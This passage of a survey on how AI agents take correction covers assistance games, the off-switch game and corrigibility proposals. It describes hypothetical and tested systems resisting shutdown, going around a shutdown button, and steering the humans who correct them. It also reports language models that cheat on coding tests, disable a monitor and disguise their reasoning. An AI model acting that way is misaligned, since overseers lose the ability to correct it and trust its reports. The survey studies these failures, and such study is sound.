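The maths problems are at primary-school level, so the models were clearly able to solve them. In code repair, where an agent can run tests, the scores of two of these four models barely fell, but some other models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero after the changes. GPT-5.1 easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, and agents in these runs spent most of their calls searching the code.

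Repeating the user's instructions helps. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 93 when it got the full instruction at once and 59 when it got the instruction in pieces. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised the score from 59 to 77. Restating them at every turn raised it only to 65, perhaps because the early answers were still in the conversation. The Decoder reports that the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests and starting a new conversation from the summary. This also lets the user correct the summary.

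Developers can also train models to wait. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to hold back its answer while details were still arriving, and its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 45% to 72%. An agent that waits has fewer wrong assumptions to undo, but waiting can't help when the principal changes their mind after the work is done.

### What to keep, patch or discard

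After an agent finds the right goal, some of the work it did for the wrong one may still be fine, and careless changes can break that work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six older models through eight turns of changes to a program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had worked earlier.

Starting again avoids this but wastes whatever was still good. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, treats a plan as a network of steps, each with a saved result, a cost, and links to the steps it used. When the user's request changes, the agent decides whether to keep, patch or discard each result. The manager's report might look like this after she asks for twelve months:

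| Step | What it relied on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Download the sales ledger | Which company | Keep |
| Pick out sales from August to October | Which months | Patch, by adding the nine earlier months |
| Calculate each product's share of those sales | The sales picked out in the previous step | Discard |
| Set up the bank's template | Which bank | Keep |

An agent is likely to get the third step wrong. The instruction to calculate each product's share hasn't changed, but the result is out of date because the sales figures used in it have changed.

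Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can handle such steps both safely and with the least work if it looks at each step alone. For example, two plans may both contain a step whose own instruction the user hasn't changed. In the first plan, the step's input is also unaffected, so the agent should keep its result. In the second, the input is out of date, so the result is too. The step looks identical in both plans when seen alone, so the rule has to treat it the same way. Keeping the result means reusing a wrong one in the second plan, while patching or discarding it wastes work in the first.

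The language model only has to identify what kind of change the user has made. An ordinary program then follows the links between steps to find every affected step, and a planner finds the most efficient way to finish. For a hotel search, "also check the reviews" adds a requirement and leaves the earlier results valid. "Never mind the fancy options" removes a requirement, so the agent drops the rating filter and widens the list it was about to rank. "I'd rather be near the airport" replaces the location, so the location filter and everything after it are out of date.

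In 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, finishing this way with correct labels used an average of 68 units, compared with 119 for starting again, a saving of 43%. Every answer was correct, whereas keeping all the old results gave correct answers in only 67% of cases. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible saving when it judged each step separately, and 90% when it classified the change once, from everyday wording. In a harder set of artificial plans, three models achieved between 0% and 28% of the saving when they judged each step separately, and all of it when they classified the change once.

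The method depends on a complete record of what each step relied on. Chowdhury suggests treating a step with unknown dependencies as if it depended on everything, which is safe but means redoing more work. Gaps in the record matter particularly when the agent has misread its principal. If the agent never wrote down "third quarter means July to September" as an assumption, nothing in the record connects that assumption to the steps built on it. The tests also used changes that were written from templates or paraphrased, and changes from real users may be harder to classify.

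### When the mistake is still in the world

Some steps have effects that remain after the agent discards the saved result. If the agent has emailed the wrong table to the bank, the bank will still have the wrong figures even if the agent deletes the email from its own log.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when someone rewrites an agent's log to remove a mistake without fixing the mistake itself. They took 319 simulated tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as a meal in a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. A note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of the next few values that ended up correct to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the log so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value lowered that share to 44%, from 50% with the original log. The right value was in the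 log both times, but the rewritten log also made it look as if nothing was left to fix.

That explanation is probably incomplete, because most of the loss came from values other than the one in the rewritten entry. A second experiment supports the general point, since agents finished more tasks when the log was accurate. When a database change hadn't happened, they finished 45% of tasks if the log recorded a failure and 28% if it recorded a success. When the change had happened, they finished 49% if the log recorded a success and 38% if it recorded a failure.

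Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote mistakes instead of just deleting them. They cite work by Gumaan in which very small models repeated a failed action most often when they retried with the failed step deleted.

Li and colleagues' replays seem to suggest the opposite, since removing a bad reply often helped, but a wrong answer in a chat changes nothing outside it. In one of Chowdhury's tests, GPT-5 continued tasks after the user had changed the request. It passed 11% of the time when given the work so far and the full message history, the same as when it started over, and 52% when given the same work and a fresh summary of what was done and what remained. An agent can therefore discard its old reasoning as long as it keeps an accurate account of what it has changed. For the manager, that account should record that the bank has the wrong table and needs the right one.

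### Storing a correction for later tasks

People don't want to keep making the same correction, but what they say is often hard to turn into a rule. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 messages in which programmers corrected a coding agent or clarified what they wanted. In 135 of them, the programmer pointed out a problem without saying what the result should be.

LiveAsset therefore reads each correction together with the work before it and the revised work after it. In one example, a user is reviewing a hair styler. She first asks how it helps on busy mornings, then objects when the agent invents a figure for the time she saves. From these exchanges, the system stores:

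- an explanation of the context and the reason, here that personal claims in a review should reflect her actual experience
- requirements it can check, such as leaving a placeholder when her timing is unknown
- facts, such as that she has busy mornings and hasn't timed the styler

When a new request arrives, LiveAsset gives the agent what it has stored about similar past situations. Before the agent's reply reaches the user, a checker marks each requirement and fact as met, unmet or not applicable, and sends the work back if any are unmet. Later corrections add to or revise the stored entries, but earlier requirements stay in place unless the user contradicts them.

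Liu and colleagues compared LiveAsset with agents that saw nothing from the earlier sessions and with agents that saw the complete record. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test and model | Nothing | Complete record | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same research tasks again, GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Same research tasks again, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Changed office tasks, GPT-6 Luna | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
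| Changed office tasks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

LiveAsset did best when the same task came up again. On changed tasks, the advantage was small with one model and reversed with the other, so condensing a correction can lose something from the original exchange. The users were also simulated.

A stored correction can do harm if the agent applies it in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which language models misjudged which past information was relevant and used personal details unnecessarily. If the manager's agent stores "her reports cover twelve months", it will get the next quarterly report for her board wrong. Storing "The bank wants twelve months because its terms changed" is much safer because it includes the reason. Keeping explanations seems to help. When the researchers hid them from the agent and the checker, the share of requirements met fell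 by 3 to 14 percentage points. They did not measure how often LiveAsset applied a requirement where it didn't belong.

The explanation is also the agent's interpretation of what happened. If the agent decides that the manager wanted twelve months because she dislikes short tables, the checker will use that reason to decide which later reports the rule covers, and send back a correct three-month table.

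## Whether uncertainty about the goal makes an agent accept correction

A principal can also correct an agent by stopping it. Suppose the manager sees her agent about to email a table to the bank and reaches for the stop button. If the agent only wants to serve her and thinks she may know something it doesn't, it has a reason to let her press the button. Researchers disagree about how long that reason lasts.

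### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that has an action in mind but isn't sure the person wants it. The robot can:

- act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off

The robot counts only what the outcome is worth to her, and being off is worth 0.

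Suppose sending the email is worth 10 to the manager if the table is right and −10 if it is wrong. The agent thinks the table is right with probability p. It also thinks she will make the wrong decision with probability e, either by stopping a good email or by allowing a bad one. Then:

value of sending at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

value of waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

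Waiting is better than sending at once only if e is less than 1 − p.

| Agent's probability that the table is right | Send at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Never better |

If p is below 50%, sending at once is worse than switching off, so the agent compares waiting with switching off, which is worth 0, and waits if e is less than p.

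Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never the worse choice if she always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad for her. But a robot that is certain what the action is worth will wait only for someone who never makes a mistake. The person's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information about what she wants. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would provide no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed.

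For a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they derive this formula:

incentive to wait = variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × chance that she overrules the robot

The variance measures how unsure the robot is about the action's value. Responsiveness measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it is worth more to her. The last part is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Sometimes the robot should not wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone.

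The size of a possible mistake matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Waiting is better than acting when the losses the person would prevent are larger than the gains she would block by mistake. If the wrong email would cost the manager 500 instead of 10, an agent that was 99% sure of its table would wait for her even if she made the wrong decision a third of the time.

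### Confidence that the agent hasn't earned

The agent does this calculation with its own probabilities. Suppose it is 99% sure its table is right, but tables like this one are right only 60% of the time, and the manager errs 5% of the time. The agent expects 9.8 from sending at once and 9.4 from waiting, so it sends the email. In fact, sending at once earns 2 on average, and waiting earns 5.5.

An agent can easily become 99% sure by mistake, for example when the true goal is missing from the list of goals it considers. In the off-switch game, that agent has the same incentive to act as one that is 99% sure for good reasons.

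*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's goals. The paper warns that machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty risk disabling their off switches.

Developers can't solve this just by making agents as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that knows almost nothing about what the manager wants will let her stop it, but it will have little idea what to propose.

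### When the game repeats or questions have a cost

The original game has one round, and waiting carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave (2022) change both assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. The first is worth −1 to the person each time and the second is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut off.

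In a one-round game the robot would obey, because 0 is better than −1. With 99 rounds left, it can do better by staying on, doing nothing this round, and proposing the second action in the next. If she approves, it can earn up to 99 points. The robot has understood her objection to the first action, but it ignores her instruction to shut off.

The robot obeys again if the person can also say "wait", which means it should not take this action but can stay on. Someone who thinks a better action is available would then say "wait", so the robot can infer from "shut off" that it has nothing useful left to do. But this fix works only if the person uses the two commands correctly. Freedman and Gleave note that people find long plans hard to judge, so a robot may start to treat some shutdown orders as mistakes.

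A robot could ask about one small step at a time, since small steps are easier to judge, but Freedman and Gleave note that the burden of so many questions would add up. In the email example, suppose each question takes up 1 point's worth of the manager's time and attention. An agent that is more than 90% sure will then send the email without asking, even if she never makes a mistake.

A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* questions whether small steps are always easy to judge. If an agent asked someone to approve each bit it sent over the internet, she would have no idea what she was approving.

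Freedman and Gleave note that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. This is much less dangerous than going ahead anyway, and they suggest studying how reliable this "near-corrigible" behaviour is.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An agent may bypass its principal even if she never makes a mistake and it knows how much every outcome is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

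| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, and the user can't tell from the question which code it has written, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0. The average value is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, even though the user loses a point whenever the assistant runs old code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known.

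Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a second example, the user's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When she can see only the first digit, the assistant's best plan is always to ask, which earns 1 on average. When she can see the full number, the best plan earns 1.33, but the assistant asks about only one of its two types of code. Garber and colleagues explain that the extra information allows a better combination of outcomes, which happens to require less asking. They don't know how common such cases are.

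Letting the assistant send limited messages can have the same effect. But if it can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without losing anything. In the first example, it would tell her which code it had written, and she would run the code only when the two versions matched. The average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

### A sign error that uncertainty can't fix

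So far the agent has at least known how to value the possible outcomes. Carey examines what happens when a programming error corrupts the reward function.

In Carey's games, a system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is always worth 1. The risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, but the system can learn about it from the action she recommends.

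In 10% of systems, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. These systems calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so they always take the risky action. They are uncertain about θ, but even learning its value correctly would not change what they do.

A faulty system meets the disastrous case 5% of the time, which costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the person's average result is:

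0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

No advice she gives can make this positive. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because a faulty system assigns an expected value of at least 2 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down.

Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when told to, regardless of its reward function. The person can now recommend the safe action every time and press the button if the system starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, so her average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

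This gain disappears if the system can avoid the situation where the button works. A faulty system that knows about the hard-coded rule will go around the button to get the 54 points it expects. Carey tries to remove this incentive by changing the system's reward for shutting down.

| What the system earns for shutting down | What happens | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A faulty system avoids the button | No |
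| A large reward | Working systems shut down too, so nobody gains anything | No, she gets 0 |
| What it would have earned by carrying on, if avoiding the button costs a little | A faulty system lets her shut it down | Yes, 0.9 |
| What it would have earned by carrying on, if avoiding the button pays a little | A faulty system avoids the button | No |

The last two rows differ only in whether avoiding the button has a small cost or a small benefit. Carey considers a benefit as realistic as a cost, since a system might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. A more careful version could make the system indifferent between the two routes, but then nothing would determine which one it took.

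These games don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot calculates its probabilities and rewards correctly. Milli and colleagues make the same assumption when they show that a robot can do better by disobeying bad orders. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions fail. The button should therefore rely on a small piece of code that engineers can verify separately, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

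### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the goal only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then choose for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions are informative.

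Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this limitation into a general objection. The argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. In its example, an AI system thinks one of three goals is right. The system starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the right goal is the second or the third, with equal probability.

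Suppose the system could score 100 on either goal by pursuing it directly, but would then score 0 on the other. People working without the system would score 60 on whichever goal is right.

| What the system does | If the second goal is right | If the third goal is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the second goal | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursues the third goal | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromises between them | 40 | 40 | 40 |
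| Shuts down and leaves it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Without the last row, the system would shut down, even though people are less capable than it is. With the last row, it has a better option. The general argument has five premises:

1. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain does so because people know something about its goal that it doesn't.
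2. People's knowledge of the goal must affect what they do, or deferring to them would be pointless. The agent can therefore learn about the goal by observing them.
3. Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If some uncertainty remains, it pursues the average of the remaining goals, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The goal it ends up with may be far from what people want, because its starting probabilities or its way of learning were wrong.
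5. A capable agent can foresee this, so it will avoid shutdown now in order to learn and act later.

If all five are true, the agent will eventually be no easier to correct than one that had the same wrong goal from the start. It will also resist changes to how it learns, because those would lead it to a different goal.

The third premise can hold even if the agent remains uncertain. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* explains that an agent is cautious because of the information it still expects to gain. If an agent is evenly split between two goals but thinks nothing it could observe would change that, it will behave exactly like an agent whose fixed goal is the average of the two.

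Arbital also considers designing the agent to believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. That would undermine the second premise, but it would also remove the reason to defer. If people would behave the same way whichever goal was right, stopping the agent wouldn't lead to a result better suited to the right goal.

### Replies from defenders of assistance games

An agent that has learned the right goal doesn't need to defer. If the last row of the table is correct, the programmers would be wrong to shut the system down, since they would get 60 instead of 90. In a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepts that such a system would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls the system "aligned but not corrigible" and would be content with it if the other problems with learning the goal were solved.

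Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI, debated the argument with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell says that continuing to observe people is an action, and that an agent has reason to ask permission to do so unless observing is certain to be harmless. For example, an agent that stays on might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

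This reply seems to work only while the agent is unsure whether staying on is good. In the table, avoiding shutdown scores higher than shutting down under both goals, so the agent prefers to avoid shutdown whichever goal is right. According to the off-switch game's result, it would then let a person decide whether to switch it off only if that person never makes mistakes.

Russell objects mainly to the fourth premise. He says the argument describes an AI that is "100% certain of a very bad U", where U is its idea of what people want. In the post's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. Russell says an AI would end up like this only if its designers gave every goal without paperclips a starting probability of zero.

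He adds that a small mistake might not matter. If the AI's final goal gave people 99.9% of what the true goal would have given them, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky replies that no one knows how to write a rule for learning goals that would get anywhere near this close. He expects that any rule we can state today would leave the AI with a goal whose pursuit would destroy everything people value. If someone did find a perfect rule, people could trust the resulting AI to act without supervision, but it still wouldn't let them correct it, even to add a line of code they had left out.

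Russell also objects to the claim that learning human values only moves the problem to a different level. He argues that someone who can't find the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head makes progress by writing down a method for calculating it. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full list of them, but he doesn't think this makes an AI with the wrong rule any easier to shut down.

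### Where the two sides differ

According to the post, the central disagreement is over the fourth premise, which concerns whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want and people couldn't correct it. Russell's case holds if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's holds if it can. The two sides mostly agree about what would follow from the premise.

Gleave makes the connection with Carey's games in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, your asking for chocolate may not change its mind, because it may decide that you are biased against admitting what you like. This is harmless if you do love vanilla, but it is a serious problem if the AI's model of you is wrong.

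Several results covered earlier make the fourth premise hard to dismiss. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, and Skalse and Abate showed that a slightly wrong discount factor can reverse a choice. So a model of people that is 99.9% right doesn't guarantee 99.9% of the value. These results show that large errors are possible, but they don't show that every learning rule leads to one. None of them supports Yudkowsky's prediction that the outcome would be catastrophic.

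For a task like the manager's report, the agent can also read her messages and the company's files, and the worst mistakes are easier to rule out. The argument is much more worrying for a highly capable system with a broad goal, because its mistakes could affect everyone and people might not get a second try.

It is also unclear how far either side's reasoning applies to language models. MIRI first objects in the post that nobody knows how to make an AI trained by today's methods reason as an assistance game requires. Russell replies that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. An agent built on a language model may let its manager stop it, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to any calculation about what she knows.

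Arbital suggests that uncertainty would keep an agent correctable only if, when people tried to shut it down, the agent concluded that its reasoning would go wrong even after taking their attempt into account. But agents normally treat such an attempt as one more piece of evidence, update their beliefs, and trust the result.

The comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that questioned small steps describes this gap as a difference between levels of correction. In an assistance game, people can correct the agent's beliefs about the goal, but not the rule it uses to form those beliefs. Suppose the manager's agent treats silence as approval, and she tells it, "When I don't reply, it doesn't mean I agree." She is trying to change the rule. Unless the agent's designers allowed for such a change, it can use her sentence only as evidence about which quarters she wants.

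## Accepting correction that the agent believes is mistaken

The manager has told her agent that when she doesn't reply, it doesn't mean she agrees. Suppose that over a year, the agent has seen her go on to use nearly every table she didn't comment on, and it concludes that she is wrong about her own habits. To accept her correction, it would have to stop treating her silence as agreement, even though its evidence supports that rule.

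Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced that word for AI systems that cooperate with correction. In their definition, a corrigible agent must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
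- stay correctable as it changes, and build other agents only if they are correctable too

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define it more briefly as following a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. Neither definition requires the agent to agree. The agent can tell the manager why it thinks her silence is informative, as long as it then does what she says and doesn't slant the evidence to change her mind.

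### An agent that knows it may be faulty

An agent that is unsure of its goal may still refuse this kind of correction. In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction. They expect that if it does anything alarming, they can stop it by saying they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know what satisfies people most, so it tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to prevent it from drugging people. The programmers can tell it which drug works better, but they can't convince it that it shouldn't be drugging people.

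Penalising the AI for deception wouldn't be enough either, because the AI would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing the programmers that their definition of deception had missed. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer a system that never has an incentive to influence its programmers in these ways.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes such a system, which would see itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished design that may contain errors and that people outside it are trying to correct. It would distrust even its own predictions of those corrections. Suppose the manager's agent is sure that she would ask for one small change to the table if she saw it. An ordinary agent might make the change itself and send the table to the bank. The agent Arbital describes would show her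 the table anyway, because its prediction might come from the same faulty understanding as the table.

Programming the agent to assume a 5% chance that its reasoning is wrong wouldn't prevent fully updated deference. Arbital calls for a kind of doubt that the agent can't average away, but acknowledges that this is hard to formalise.

Arbital suggests that the attitude may have a simple core that doesn't depend on human values, so aliens building a corrigible AI would arrive at the same principle. The attitude would be difficult to test, though, because an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then apply the principle differently once it is more capable. Arbital therefore treats this general attitude as a second line of defence, alongside specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

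### Why a learner may steer its own correction

An agent that learns its goal from people already has some goal while it is learning, and may use the old goal to judge the new one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance it is supposed to bake cakes and a 50% chance it is supposed to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts.

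| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask, judging the result by its present mixture of goals | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1 |
| Don't ask, and cause three deaths | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, judging the result by whichever goal the answer supports | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

An agent won't ask its principal a question if it uses its present goals to judge what it would do after hearing the answer. Designers can avoid this design error by having the agent judge those later actions by the goal it would hold at that point.

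But the agent can still go wrong if it can predict the answer. If it knows the answer would be "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would still be worth 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would want to ask, and would even make sacrifices to get the answer it wanted. Armstrong lists ways an agent could influence the answer, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when that person is tired, and asking a leading question.

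To prevent this, he proposes that no action should change the probability the agent expects to give each goal:

expected probability of a goal after any action = its probability now

Under this rule, an agent that is certain the answer will be "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, an agent that expected to hear "the right goal is whichever one is harder" would avoid finding out, even though this answer favours neither cakes nor deaths overall. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition.

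He does describe an agent that doesn't care whether its goal changes. Suppose it expects to score 100 on its old goal, u, and 30 on a new one, v. When it switches, its designers adjust its total:

new total = v − expected v if it switches + expected u if it doesn't

On average this comes to 30 − 30 + 100 = 100, the same as if the agent had kept the old goal, so it has no reason to block or cause the change. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that allows the change, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

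### Making correction the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI models whose one overriding goal is to make their principal better able to understand, guide and correct them. A model whose goal is to produce an accurate report has a reason to resist a manager who is about to make the report less accurate. If it also had a separate goal of accepting correction, it would have to trade the two off. A model whose only goal is to help the manager understand, guide and correct it would produce the report because she asked for it, and would have no reason to defend the report against her changes.

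If told to maximise a company's profits, such a model would first ask over what period and by what methods. It would also make sure its principal could change or halt the work at any time. It would try to stay switched on only to remain useful to her, and a shutdown command would immediately override that aim.

One objection is that designers may fail to give the model this goal. Harms proposed, and later withdrew, a formula for the principal's power that compared how well people did against a baseline. The baseline turned out to describe ordinary cases in which people ask for what they want, so an AI could raise its score by making those cases turn out terribly. Harms answers the broader objection by arguing that the ability to correct an agent is a much simpler target than everything people value, so training is more likely to get close to it.

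That reply is still largely untested. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no one had followed up the idea with benchmarks or training runs. Potham and Harms plan to train models of different sizes, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to see whether the goal holds up as capability grows.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the original goal, whatever it is. In one example, an agent in a grid world has to reach a target and crosses a tile on the way that sometimes sends a shutdown request. A detour leads to a button that disables these requests. Punishing the agent for refusing requests makes it take the detour and press the button, while rewarding it for accepting them makes it seek them out.

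Hudson changes the agent's reward in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse requests at no cost, so that it has no reason to make the detour.
2. Pay it for each action as soon as it chooses, using the score the original goal would predict if it refused all requests. Pay this whether or not it actually refuses, and make the agent care only about this immediate payment.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting requests.

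Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile requests a shutdown half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The agent also loses no performance before a request arrives, as long as its surroundings respond only to its actions, not to the goal behind them.

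In a version with two shutdown tiles, the designers had approved only one as a way to correct the agent. Agents trained with the changed reward usually disabled the unapproved tile and left the other alone, as intended, while agents given standard training almost never did. In a second experiment, a large reward for accepting corrections worked about as well, but agents trained with it sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for a correction.

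Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw they meant to cheat.

| What the model did, on average | Told to pass the tests | Also told it could disable the monitor | Told to pursue the changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
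| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The new goal nearly eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, but the models cheated as often as before. Hudson's method makes an agent correctable without improving its goal, so somebody still has to notice the problem. The models also received the new goal as a written instruction, so they may have been following it as they would any other instruction. That is weaker evidence than a disposition that lasts through training would be. Hudson expects training to work better but hasn't yet tried it on language models.

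The method also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking correction when doing so has no downside for it. Hudson therefore recommends ensuring that disrupting the correction channel has at least a slight downside for the agent.

### Letting corrections reach the rules

Hudson's method lets people replace an agent's goal, but the manager wants to change how her agent interprets her. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that people should be able to correct every level of an agent's learning, including its rules for interpreting feedback.

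Suppose the manager's agent starts at 50% for calendar quarters and 50% for fiscal quarters, and treats each day of her silence as twice as likely if she wants calendar quarters. Four silent days raise the probability of calendar quarters to 94% (odds of 16 to 1). If she then says her silence means nothing, the agent should go back and count each silent day as equally likely under both goals, which returns the probability to 50%. If it only added her statement to its existing evidence, it could stay near 94%.

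Demski also wants people to be able to criticise a way of reasoning without pointing to a bad result. The manager could tell the agent to stop inferring her wishes from which emails she opens, even if its guesses so far had been right. A component that supervised the agent's reasoning wouldn't be enough, because nobody could correct that component's own reasoning. Adding more levels of supervision would raise the same problem, and people can comment on only so many levels, so the agent would have to apply what it learned at one level to the others.

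It isn't clear how to do the mathematics. An idea about how to judge ideas also applies to itself, so the agent's trust in that idea may depend on how much the agent already trusts it. Demski says in a comment that updating such a system on new evidence seems to break the ordinary rules of probability. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in 2021, notes that a learner that takes feedback about itself would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Two such learners might never reach the same conclusions. The review accepts this in a research agenda, which sets out open problems without claiming to solve them.

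Demski's requirements would let the manager correct more, but they don't remove the agent's incentive to influence her. An agent with Armstrong's problem could still look for the person most likely to approve its favourite rule.

### Repairing itself from a rough start

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent need not start out perfectly corrigible. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes him as saying that an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass the distortion on to any agent it built. But a corrigible agent would try to remove the distortion, because it knows the overseer would want a better version. Researchers picture this as a basin, in which an agent that starts anywhere on the slope rolls towards the bottom.

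Jeremy Gillen criticises this picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal the leaks, but the builder needs a theory of storms, salt and rust to find the flaws that those tests can't reveal.

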